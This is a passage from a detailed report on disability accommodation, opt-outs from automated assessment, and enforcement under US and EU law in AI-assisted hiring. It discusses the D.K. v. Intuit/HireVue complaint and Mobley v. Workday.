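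The employer must also consider accommodations for the hiring process separately from accommodations for the job. In one of the EEOC's examples, a deaf applicant asks for a sign language interpreter for an interview, and the employer cancels because it assumes it would have to employ an interpreter full-time. This violates the ADA. The employer should have held the interview with an interpreter, then asked how much the applicant would need one on the job. Romero (2026) covers a recent allegation against UPS in *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter*. Software could make the mistake in the EEOC's example if it predicted from an accommodation request that someone would be expensive to employ.

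### Asking after a poor result

Applicants may not discover a problem until they are halfway through a test or have failed it. According to the EEOC, they can ask for an accommodation at any time during the application process. In its 2022 guidance, the agency advised people with a poor automated rating to contact the employer or vendor immediately. They could ask for a different test or format, or explain how they could do the job well despite the result. The agency also advised employers to train staff to handle such requests.

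This doesn't give everyone with a disability a second attempt. In another of the EEOC's examples, an applicant with paraplegia can't get into an office that has two steps at the entrance, so the employer arranges a typing test elsewhere. She fails, and the employer doesn't have to do anything more, because moving the test had already removed the barrier. An applicant who fails because a screen reader couldn't read half the questions is in a different position, since her score is a poor measure of her ability.

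Screening software often makes late requests for accommodation difficult. It may reject the applicant within seconds, close her account and notify her from an address that doesn't accept replies. A rule against repeating a test may then prevent her from retaking it, even if a recruiter wants to help. CISA requires applicants to get approval for an accommodation before they begin the HireVue interview. Federal agencies are covered by a different law, the Rehabilitation Act, but a private employer that applied the same rule strictly would turn away people who could not have known in advance that they would need an accommodation.

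An employer could add a contact address to every rejection message and wait a few days before making the rejection final. Telling applicants which stage they failed would also help, because someone who receives only "we have decided not to proceed" can't know whether the cause was her résumé or a three-second limit on each question.

### Scoring an applicant who took a different test

Applicants who receive an accommodation must get the same consideration as everyone else. This is easy to overlook because the request may look finished once the applicant has taken another test or skipped the original one, but the ranking software still has to process the result.

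Suppose an employer weights the résumé at 30 percent, an online test at 40 percent and an interview at 30 percent, and shortlists everyone with a total of at least 70. One applicant scores 80 for her résumé and 85 for her interview, and the employer excuses her from the test because of a disability. If the software treats the missing test as zero, her total is 0.3 × 80 + 0.3 × 85 = 49.5, and she is not shortlisted because she received an accommodation.

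The software could instead ignore the test and divide by the remaining weight, which gives her 49.5 ÷ 0.6 = 82.5. But this can be too generous. If the average applicant scores 80 on the résumé, 60 on the test and 80 in the interview, their total is 72. Excusing the same person from the test raises the total to 80. The software could remove most of this advantage by comparing each score with other applicants' scores on the same part before combining the parts.

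An alternative test of the same skill is usually better than no test, since the skill may matter for the job. The score has to be on the same list as the other applicants' scores before a recruiter starts reading it. If a person marks an applicant's spoken answers two days after the software has ranked everyone else, somebody needs to add that applicant back to the list.

The recruiter usually doesn't need to know how an applicant took the test. A label such as "extra time" next to a score strongly suggests a disability and could affect the recruiter's opinion of the applicant. Before buying a product, an employer should check whether recruiters see such a label and whether it can be switched off. The Department of Justice says public employers may need to make sure asking for an accommodation does not hurt an applicant's chances, and hiding the label is a simple way to help.

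### Where the medical information goes

The EEOC says that employers must keep medical information from an accommodation request confidential and store it apart from the personnel file. The underlying regulation, as reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Medical examinations and inquiries specifically permitted*, requires "separate forms" and "separate medical files" for medical information that an employer collects from applicants after a conditional offer. Managers may learn about necessary restrictions and accommodations, but they aren't entitled to the whole file. The Great Lakes ADA Center's legal brief *Confidentiality Requirements Under the ADA* (2018) describes the ADA's protection as covering all applicants and employees.

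Many screening systems are instead designed to put everything about a candidate on one page. The applicant's message to the chatbot about her slow hands could be saved in a transcript, then included in a model's summary, and then in the text another model uses to rank her. Deleting the transcript afterward would not undo the ranking.

The software should move an accommodation request out of the ordinary chat as soon as it recognises one. The staff member who handles the request can keep the reason and any evidence in a restricted file, and send the testing system only an instruction such as "allow 120 minutes". Keeping this information separate is harder in recorded interviews, because an applicant may explain her condition on camera. The employer may then need to remove that part before the hiring manager watches the rest.

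### D.K., Intuit and HireVue

A complaint against Intuit, a software company, and HireVue involves many of these steps. D.K., a Pawnee woman who is Deaf, speaks English with a deaf accent and uses American Sign Language. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she began seasonal work for Intuit in late 2019, helping customers with their taxes. She asked for human captioning of customer calls, but Intuit refused, so she used automatic captions.

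Customers rated her highly, but Intuit's software gave her a low score for how well she followed call scripts. She and her manager found that the software was not recognising her speech correctly. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat instead of correcting the measurement. In 2021 it promoted her to a role supporting a team of about 400 tax associates, and she earned a bonus every year. In 2023 she joined the company's accessibility team and told its chair that HireVue interviews might exclude disabled applicants. She heard of no action in response.

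In spring 2024, D.K. applied to become a seasonal manager after her manager encouraged her. On June 21, Intuit invited her to a HireVue video interview. The invitation mentioned that the questions were timed, but it contained nothing about accommodations and gave only an address for technical support.

D.K. already worked for Intuit, so she knew how to request an accommodation. She asked for a human captioner because she knew HireVue did not subtitle everything its recorded interviewer said. She did not ask for a sign language interpreter because, in her experience, the interpreters Intuit provided struggled with complex tax terms. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue, but she found no such option when she started the interview. She relied instead on Chrome's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. The assessment took her about three hours.

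Intuit rejected D.K. on August 13. In September she received feedback advising her to give more concise and direct answers, project confidence and "practice active listening". She later described that last suggestion as deeply offensive to her as a Deaf woman.

On March 19, 2025, the ACLU filed charges for her with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division, alleging disability and race discrimination under federal and Colorado law. Both companies told the trade news site HR Dive that the allegations are entirely without merit. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said the complaint was mistaken about the technology, because "Intuit did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment".

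If Friedman is right, the claim that AI misheard D.K.'s accent and gave her a low score is much weaker. There was already little evidence of automated scoring, since D.K. inferred from the sender's address and the generic wording that HireVue's software had produced the feedback. But Friedman's reply doesn't address the complaint about captions. If poor captions caused D.K. to misunderstand a question, a human reviewer might also have concluded that she was a bad listener.

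Intuit did not have to provide a human captioner merely because D.K. preferred one. Complete, accurate subtitles might have been an effective alternative, so the dispute depends largely on what subtitles she saw. The complaint says in one place that she had no option to turn on subtitles and in another that parts of the audio lacked them. D.K.'s own account says that subtitles were missing for some of the content. All three descriptions could be true if HireVue had built subtitles into only some of the videos. An investigator could probably check this by opening the same interview.

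Intuit might also argue that D.K. should have reported the missing subtitles before she finished, since the complaint describes no further request. She would presumably reply that Intuit already had her request and a warning about HireVue. Even if the captions were inadequate, she would have to persuade an agency or court that this was a failure to accommodate her. To prove that she was denied the promotion because of it, she would need further evidence about the other candidates. When the ACLU filed the complaint, Intuit had given her only a few documents from her personnel file.

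The agencies first investigate and may try to broker a settlement, according to Fisher Phillips. D.K. can go to court within 90 days of receiving a right-to-sue letter. Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page from one of the organisations representing her, lists no outcome. No decision or settlement appears to be public, so the charges may still be pending or have ended privately.

### Why applicants may not ask

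D.K. considered the HireVue interview unsuitable for deaf applicants but did not ask Intuit to waive it because, according to the ACLU, she feared that asking would hurt her chances. She was an experienced employee who knew whom to contact and had served on the accessibility team. An outside applicant would have had less information and no record at the company to rely on. We can't tell from one account how common this fear is.

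Applicants have reason to fear that asking for an accommodation will hurt their chances. In a field experiment on accounting jobs, employers showed less interest in applicants who disclosed a disability. The EEOC (2022) told applicants that employers may not retaliate against them for requesting an accommodation, but an applicant who receives a standard rejection cannot tell whether her request affected the decision.

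The number of requests is therefore a poor guide to how many people need an accommodation. Suppose 2,000 people take a timed test and six ask for more time. If another 54 needed more time but were afraid to ask or did not know they could, the test would cause problems for 3 percent of the people who took it. An employer who counted only requests would put the figure at 0.3 percent.

Employers can reduce the number of applicants who have to ask by building in as much accessibility as possible from the start, as the CSULB guide recommends. For a video interview, that would include accurate subtitles on every question, which would have met at least part of D.K.'s need without a request. Employers can also let any applicant choose another format without giving a reason, so that the choice doesn't reveal a disability.

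## Opting out of automated assessment

An opt-out lets applicants choose another assessment format without giving a reason. It differs from an accommodation and from human review after a rejection in who can ask, when they can ask and whether the employer may refuse.

### Accommodation, opt-out and review

Suppose an applicant who stammers is invited to a recorded interview that software will score. If she mentions her stammer and asks for a change, she is requesting an accommodation. The employer generally has to provide one but may ask for evidence of the disability. The software may still score her, perhaps with a setting that tolerates longer pauses.

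She could instead opt out by asking for a person to assess her from the start, without explaining why. Someone who merely dislikes talking to a camera could do the same. Title I of the ADA doesn't give either of them a right to opt out this way.

She could also record the interview and, if the software rejects her, ask a person to review her application. A review can correct a bad score, but by then the employer may have filled the interview places, and a reviewer who sees the score may tend to agree with it.

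A recruiter who answers "we don't offer opt-outs" to an applicant who has mentioned a stammer has refused an accommodation request without considering it. Even when an employer does offer an opt-out, it is not always enough. A deaf applicant who swaps an automated interview for a phone call from a recruiter is no better off, and the employer still owes her an accommodation.

Employers sometimes point out that a person approves the software's recommendations. But Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) observe in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* that this approval step gives applicants nothing they can invoke, and that the person may defer to the software.

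### What each law grants

The right to an accommodation comes from the ADA and state disability law. Newer laws on automated hiring deal mainly with notice, opt-outs and review. As of early December 2026, none of the US laws in this table gives applicants an enforceable right to a human assessment instead of an automated one.

| Law | Opt-out for any reason | Human review after rejection | Status in December 2026 |
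|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Applicants may ask, but employers may refuse | No | In force |
| Illinois video interview law | Applicants may refuse AI analysis, but have no right to an alternative | No | In force |
| Illinois AI amendments (HB 3773) | No | No | In force, without detailed notice rules |
| California civil rights regulations | No | No | In force |
| California privacy rules | Yes, with wide exceptions | Employers may offer it instead of an opt-out | Compliance due January 1, 2027 |
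| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | Yes | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to notify applicants at least ten business days before using an automated tool and to let them "request an alternative selection process or accommodation". *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, by the research organisation Data & Society, describes this as a right to request alternative methods. But the city's implementing rules say that employers don't have to provide an alternative process, so an employer can refuse any such request unless the applicant is entitled to an accommodation under another law.

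The notice may not give applicants much time either. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an employer can post one general notice on the employment section of its website and start using the tool ten business days later. Someone who applies six months after that could be scored within seconds of submitting their application.

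Many tools also fall outside the law. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether they meet this test. A knockout rule that an employer writes itself is probably exempt, because the law applies only if a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and how much each one counts.

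A search cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found only 13 notices. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. The city agency has since become more aggressive, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated employment tools. Stricter enforcement should produce more notices and more bias audits (which leave out disability), but it can't create a right to an alternative.

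Illinois comes closer to an opt-out for AI-evaluated video interviews. Its Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, passed in 2019, requires employers to explain the AI before the interview and get the applicant's consent. They may not use AI to evaluate anyone who refuses. But the Act doesn't require them to interview that person another way, so refusing could end the application.

Illinois's 2026 amendments, known as HB 3773, contain no opt-out. They prohibit employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and require employers to give notice that they are using it. According to Foley's *Illinois Takes Aim at Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, they do not "prescribe affirmative steps" for preventing discrimination. The state proposed detailed notice rules in May 2026, withdrew them within a month, and does not appear to have replaced them. Employers must still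 comply with the statute, according to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026).

California has two sets of rules. One is its civil rights regulations, which took effect in October 2025 and prohibit automated systems that discriminate, whether intentionally or through disparate impact. They also extend liability to vendors acting as employers' agents, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026). These regulations strengthen a rejected applicant's claim but don't let applicants opt out of automated assessment.

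California's privacy rules include an opt-out, which employers already using automated tools must honour from January 1, 2027. According to Littler, the rules generally cover only mid-size and large for-profit employers, and only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The exceptions are broad, and according to the National Law Review, a business may be able to offer, instead of an opt-out, an appeal to a qualified person who can reverse the decision.

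Broadly, an exception specific to hiring lets an employer refuse an opt-out if the employer uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose without discriminating unlawfully. Most employers will probably rely on this exception, but a tool that unlawfully screens out a blind applicant arguably fails the second condition.

Colorado's SB 26-189 will require employers to give notice before using an automated tool, and will give applicants rights to an explanation, correction of errors and "meaningful human review", according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*. It covers tools that "materially influence" decisions in areas such as employment. The law replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which Colorado postponed from February to June 2026 and then repealed before it took effect. The new law applies to decisions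 from January 1, 2027, though a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The attorney general has to write the detailed rules. How useful the right to review is to applicants will depend largely on whether a review must finish while the job is still open.

European law also separates individual rights from general oversight. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a qualified right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects, along with rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. This resembles an opt-out, but it doesn't apply if a person genuinely makes the decision. The EU AI Act requires companies to ensure human oversight of certain recruitment systems, but applicants can't request it. EU bodies agreed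 in May 2026 to delay the Act's implementation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

### How an opt-out can be granted and still be worthless

Suppose 500 people apply for a job with 20 interview places, and ten of them opt out of automated assessment. The software scores the other 490 by Monday evening, and by Friday a recruiter working down the ranked list has filled all 20 places. A colleague carefully reads the ten remaining files the following week. The employer's records would show that all ten applicants got the human assessment they asked for, even though none of them could have got an interview.

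The employer probably wouldn't notice the problem from the results. If the ten were as well qualified as everyone else and were treated fairly, each would have a 4 percent chance of an interview, and there would be a 66 percent chance that none of them got one (0.96^10). The employer could see the pattern clearly only by combining results from many vacancies. If 200 people had opted out under a fair process with the same odds, the chance that none of them got an interview would be about 0.03 percent.

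An opt-out can also fail because the recruiter knows about it. A recruiter who sees a tag such as "manual review" may infer that the applicant expected to do badly on the test or has a disability. Software may also penalize applicants who opt out, since some language models have given lower scores to candidates who declined to answer a question about disability.

How much an opt-out tag reveals about disability depends on who else opts out. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are disabled, and 20 percent of them opt out, compared with 4 percent of the others. Then 20 disabled applicants and 36 others have the tag, so 36 percent of tagged applicants are disabled, compared with 10 percent of all applicants. If 20 percent of the others also opted out, the tag would reveal nothing about disability. An opt-out therefore protects disabled applicants' privacy best when many other applicants use it,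 and an employer that discourages "unnecessary" requests makes the tag more revealing.

### What a neutral route needs

The simplest way to keep places open is to book no interviews until someone has assessed the opt-out files. In the example above, the recruiter could take the software's top 40 applicants, add the ten who opted out, and have someone remove the scores from all 50 files. She would then assess them all using the same written criteria and choose 20. If the software scored people on whether they had managed a budget, for instance, she should look for that too.

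This method gives the ten applicants an advantage. They reach the final 50 without having to beat anyone, so if the recruiter chose at random, each would have a 40 percent chance of an interview instead of 4 percent. A careful recruiter should rarely prefer an average applicant to one of the best 40, but even careful recruiters make mistakes. The employer can reduce the advantage by first checking that the ten meet the same minimum requirements as everyone else. Some advantage may remain, and applicants who learn about it will have a reason to opt out.

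The files of applicants who opt out also need to look the same as everyone else's. A blank score column reveals that someone opted out as clearly as a tag would, so the recruiter should see either everyone's scores on a common scale or no scores at all. Someone outside the hiring team can keep the list of people who opted out, which the employer will need in order to check how those applicants fare.

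Applicants should be able to opt out at any time before the test deadline. If an online test is open for a week, someone who chooses the alternative on the last day shouldn't be treated as late. The invitation should explain what the alternative involves and how long it will take, because applicants can't make an informed choice between a 20-minute game and an unspecified "manual process".

An opt-out should also cover every tool that does the same job. If an applicant declines an automated interview but software still ranks her résumé, she may never reach a human interviewer. The employer should either let her opt out of both or tell her clearly that the ranking still applies.

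### How many people opt out, and how they fare

The best evidence comes from a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel, described in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment. They randomly assigned 67,056 eligible job applications to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them, with about 13,400 in the choice group. In a 2025 version of their paper, they reported that 78 percent of applicants offered the choice picked the AI, so roughly one in five preferred a person.

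That is probably higher than the rate for a typical opt-out, because these applicants chose between two equally available options and didn't have to write to anyone or risk being forgotten. The experiment also gives some reason for caution about opting out, because applicants assigned to the AI interviewer received more job offers than those assigned to a human, although human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both groups. This result is an average and doesn't show how disabled applicants fared.

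Many people leave instead of asking for an alternative. *Better Together* (2025) reports an experiment in which only 25 percent of candidates invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Most of the rest don't seem to have left for better jobs, since only 16.0 percent of them later reported a new job, compared with 21.1 percent of those who took the interview and failed it. The figures don't show how many left because of the AI, the length of the interview or an inaccessible format.

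*AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), an interview study, found that some participants deliberately avoided AI job-search tools and relied on traditional methods. One got a job after an informational interview and a further interview. Participants distinguished the AI tools they could choose to use from employers' screening systems, which they couldn't avoid. One participant worried that software would reject everyone who says they don't drive. Personal contacts can get an applicant past such a filter, but people who have been out of work for years often have few contacts.

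Job seekers say they value an opt-out. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between two imaginary hiring systems eight times, varying the systems' features at random. The table shows how much each feature increased the chance that someone would choose a system.

| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
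| A human makes the final decision, with AI screening or suggestions | 27.2 |
| Human review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Opt-out from the start | 12.9 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

The value people placed on an opt-out barely changed between error rates of 10 and 30 percent. If they valued it only as protection against mistakes, it should have mattered more at the higher rate. The researchers suggest that applicants may value fair procedures partly for their own sake, although the experiment could not establish why.

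These choices were hypothetical, and opting out had no downside, whereas a real opt-out might mean a two-week wait. The sample came from an online research panel, and the study gave no information on how accurate the human alternative would be. The review of AI recruitment research also cites two studies by Zhou and colleagues, in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' reactions to the organisation, though this does not show that more of them were hired.

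No employer or vendor appears to publish how many applicants opt out of its tools, how long those applicants wait, or how many of them are hired. Any employer that offers an opt-out could easily track all three.

### The dispute over a general right

Employers object to opt-outs mainly because of the staff time they require. If 5,000 people apply for a job and one in five opts out, someone has to read 1,000 extra files, which takes 50 hours at three minutes each. If only one in 100 opts out, it takes two and a half hours. Interviewing 1,000 people for half an hour each would take 500 hours. According to the National Law Review, Workday disclosed in court that its software had been used to reject 1.1 billion applications. Reviewing 1 percent of those by hand would mean reading 11 million files.

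An employer can also give everyone the same test and mark it in the same way, but it is hard to compare a recruiter's opinion of one applicant with software's score for another. Reading the files together, as in the example with 50 applicants, largely solves this problem for résumés. It works less well for a cognitive test, where the employer would need a different exercise that measures the same skill.

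Employers can also argue that human judgement is inconsistent and sometimes more biased than software. Field experiments on how employers respond to disclosed disabilities suggest that a recruiter could assess a disabled applicant who opts out less fairly than the software would. But this is a better reason to give recruiters written criteria and check their decisions than to deny her the choice, because most employers already trust recruiters to make the final decision.

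The strongest argument for a general right to opt out is that applicants can use it without revealing a diagnosis. To get an accommodation, they have to disclose a medical condition, and sometimes document it, before the company has decided whether to hire them. An opt-out would also help carers, former prisoners and career changers, who have no right to an accommodation.

A more accurate tool would reduce the need for an opt-out but not remove it, because even a tool with a low error rate could reject the same blind applicant at every employer that uses it.

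Cost is a much stronger argument against an opt-out at some stages than at others. A large employer might not be able to afford to give every applicant the right to a live interview, but an alternative to a reaction game may cost very little if the employer already has a work exercise that tests the relevant skill. An employer could first offer the opt-out for games, timed tests and recorded interviews, where the format causes the most trouble, then use its own figures on requests and waiting times to decide whether it can extend the opt-out to résumé screening.

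## Enforcement and lawsuits

An applicant who thinks screening software rejected her unlawfully generally has to file a charge with the EEOC before she can sue under Title I of the ADA. The agency may then sue the employer or give her a letter that allows her to sue. Its priorities have changed sharply since January 2025, so she may get less help than before, but the statute still gives her the right to sue.

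### Federal policy since 2025

In early 2025 the EEOC removed its AI pages from its website, including the 2022 document on hiring software and disability. The Department of Justice left its companion document online.

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability. The administration argues that the theory encourages racial balancing and undermines merit, according to Franczek's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025*.

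That September, an internal EEOC memo told staff to close nearly all charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month and to send right-to-sue letters by October 31, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The agency's leaders could approve limited exceptions. In *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*, Paretti thought it reasonably certain that the EEOC would no longer file disparate-impact lawsuits of its own. In October 2025, a former Amazon delivery driver whose charge the EEOC had closed sued the agency, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

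On June 4, 2026, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that gives disparate-impact claims low priority "to the maximum degree possible", according to Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. Mayer Brown's *EEOC Releases New National Enforcement Plan, Reorienting Agency Priorities* (2026) notes that the plan doesn't amend the discrimination statutes, which only Congress can do. The agency's strategic plan through fiscal 2030 mentions AI but doesn't include it in any priority or performance measure, according to Jackson Lewis.

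Five days after the EEOC adopted its enforcement plan, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that an employer who fears liability over unequal pass rates will be tempted to choose people by race to equalize the rates. The main example is New Haven, which threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it than others.

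To avoid that result, the office read Title VII narrowly, so that a practice with unequal effects is unlawful only if it reflects a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, the employer needs to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. The person suing must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would cause less of one. The office also objected to the paperwork the Uniform Guidelines call for, which includes 34 "essential" items for one kind of validation study.

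The DOJ opinion does not bind courts or protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement, according to lawyers and economists interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Some lawyers see it as groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider disparate impact altogether. One employment lawyer tells clients that courts are unlikely to hear disputes over today's hiring decisions before the president's term ends, so an employer that changes its practices now may have to defend them under a different administration.

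The government has been less consistent about the Uniform Guidelines. On June 24, 2026, two weeks after the opinion, the White House's regulatory office extended until June 2029 its approval of the record-keeping the guidelines require (DirectEmployers, 2026). In early July the EEOC announced plans to rescind both the guidelines and the record-keeping, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, dropped the guidelines from its own hiring rules that month but still requires employment practices to be job-related. The EEOC sent its proposal to the White House for review in October, according to Law360, but does not appear to have finalized the rescission by early December.

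### What this leaves for disabled applicants

The June opinion concerns only Title VII. In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel excluded the law on age discrimination from its analysis because age is not a "suspect class", a category such as race for which courts apply the strictest constitutional review. The opinion doesn't appear to mention the ADA, but the Supreme Court has not treated disability as a suspect class either, so the same reasoning would presumably exclude the ADA. The office's main objection, that employers are pressured to take race into account, also fits disability poorly, because the ADA requires employers to take disability into account, for example by giving a deaf applicant captions.

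Employers might still try to borrow the opinion's lenient reading of "business necessity", since the ADA's defence for screen-out criteria uses the same wording as Title VII. If that wording required only a rational business purpose, almost any memory game or personality test would qualify. But the office chose that reading to avoid a constitutional problem with race. The ADA's defence also fails if a reasonable accommodation would have solved the problem, a condition that Title VII lacks. A blind applicant who failed a memory game could accept that the job requires a good memory and still win, because the employer could have tested his memory without a screen.

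It is less clear whether the executive order and the EEOC's September 2025 memo affect ADA claims. No official text appears to extend the change to the ADA by name, but both documents target disparate impact in general, and some ADA claims closely resemble disparate-impact claims. If a deaf applicant complains that an employer refused her captions, the EEOC has no policy reason to drop her charge. It probably has none to drop a blind applicant's complaint about the memory game, because that concerns what happened to one person. But if a charge alleges only that a six-month gap filter rejects disabled people more than twice as often as others, staff might well close it and send a right-to-sue letter.

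The applicant would then lose a free investigation. The EEOC can demand an employer's records and go to court if the employer refuses. An applicant with only a right-to-sue letter has to find a lawyer and file a lawsuit before she can see those records, which may be the only evidence that software scored her.

The most direct federal change on disability came in August 2026, when the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors published a final rule ending the collection of disability information from applicants and employees. The rule also retired the form contractors had to use, according to Littler's *OFCCP Ends Disability Utilization Goals and Inquiries into Disability*. The rule does not change the ADA, but contractors that stop asking about disability will no longer be able to compare pass rates by disability, and those that continue may need another legal basis for asking.

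Withdrawn guidance can also matter in court. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they can still find it persuasive. In March 2026, for example, a federal judge in California relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding view that age discrimination law covers job applicants (HR Dive, 2026). An applicant can still cite the EEOC's ADA regulations, their appendix and the 2002 guidance on accommodation as persuasive authority. The example of a chatbot that rejects people with employment gaps will probably carry less weight because it appeared in the withdrawn 2022 document.

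### What the EEOC still sues over

The EEOC files few lawsuits. Littler (2026) counted about 97 suits on the merits in the fiscal year ending September 30, 2026, plus at least a dozen actions to enforce subpoenas. The agency had filed 94 merits suits the year before, and 37.2 percent of them, or about 35, included disability claims, according to Smith Gambrell & Russell (2026). In its 2026 suits, the agency focused on accommodation, including under the ADA, according to Law360's *4 Takeaways As EEOC Wraps Up 2026 Fiscal Year*.

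Several recent cases involve deaf or hard-of-hearing applicants. In September 2025 the EEOC (2025) sued Digital Intelligence Systems, a staffing company that does business as Dexian DISYS. The agency alleges that a recruiter pursued a qualified candidate for an accounting job until learning that he was hard of hearing and needed an accommodation for the interview. According to the agency, the recruiter then stopped replying, even when the candidate asked whether he was being discriminated against. In another case, the EEOC accuses an employer of refusing to hire deaf drivers although suitable technology was readily available. The agency also alleges that UPS stopped responding to a deaf applicant who needed an interpreter.

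The EEOC filed nine suits on behalf of people with hearing impairments in fiscal 2023, seven in 2024 and two in 2025, according to Seyfarth. Both of the 2025 suits were about recruiting or hiring.

A June 2025 suit deals more directly with inaccessible software. The EEOC alleges that Pearson Education failed to give blind and visually impaired employees independent access to benefits information and training. It argues that the company could have fixed this by, for example, requiring outside vendors to provide accessible portals. Benefits portals don't select applicants, but the same argument would apply to an employer whose test vendor supplies a game that a screen reader can't use. The agency sued after the executive order on disparate impact, which suggests that its retreat does not extend to accommodation claims about software.

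The EEOC's best-known case on automated rejection concerned age. It accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. An applicant had exposed the age cutoff by reapplying with a more recent birth date and getting an interview. A disabled applicant would find this test much harder to run, because an application rarely has a single field she could change to remove every sign of her disability.

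The EEOC does not appear to have ever sued over an AI screening tool's treatment of disabled applicants. Applicants may still have complained to the agency, since charges are normally confidential and an employer can settle one without a lawsuit. The complaint against Intuit and HireVue became public because the ACLU published it. But employers have no federal judgment or public settlement that shows how a court would apply the screen-out test to a scoring model.

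The available remedies also discourage individual lawsuits. In the Dexian case, the EEOC seeks lost pay, a job or its equivalent in money, and compensatory and punitive damages. Federal law allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination and for many failures to accommodate, but not for disparate impact. An applicant rejected by a neutral filter may therefore be able to recover only lost pay or the job itself. Few lawyers will sue a software company for that unless they can represent many applicants at once.

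### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor as agent

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He said he had been rejected for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability, and argued that the assessments and personality tests in the hiring process could reveal mental health conditions.

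He sued the vendor, Workday, instead of the employers, so he could challenge the same tools across many companies in one case. But he had to show that discrimination law covers a company that would never have employed him. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint. In July 2024 she rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, but held that it could be liable as an agent of its customers if his allegations were true. An agent in this sense is someone to whom an employer has delegated a function it would traditionally perform itself, such as rejecting candidates. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and let his disparate impact claims proceed, including the one under the ADA.

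Judge Lin distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that mechanically applies the employer's own criteria. On that reasoning, a vendor whose model recommends some applicants over others is more exposed to liability than one whose software enforces a limit on employment gaps set by the employer.

Under the agent theory, a deaf applicant unlawfully screened out by a vendor's tool may have a claim against both the vendor and the employer. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* advises employers to review the promises, audit rights and indemnities in their vendor contracts. An indemnity can require the vendor to repay the employer after a lawsuit.

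California law may be stricter for vendors. In June 2026 Judge Lin allowed claims under the state's Fair Employment and Housing Act to proceed, rejecting Workday's argument that it could be liable only if its customers were. She relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also held that applicants from other states could sue under California law, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. A vendor based in California might therefore face state claims from applicants anywhere in the country.

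In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, so other applicants aged 40 or over could join. More than 15,000 have joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026). The collective covers only age discrimination. Group claims about disability have to meet the stricter requirements for a class action, and the judge has not yet decided whether they do.

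### Jill Hughes's disability claim

Jill Hughes, a cancer survivor with asthma, joined the case after Mobley asked in November 2025 to add three more plaintiffs. On March 6, 2026, Judge Lin dismissed Hughes's ADA claim because the complaint contained "no factual allegations" about how Workday's products discriminated against people with physical disabilities. She allowed Hughes to try again.

Bussing explained in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the complaint was weak on Hughes's claim. It described tests that might reveal anxiety or depression, which could support Mobley's claim, but it didn't explain how a screening tool could detect cancer or asthma.

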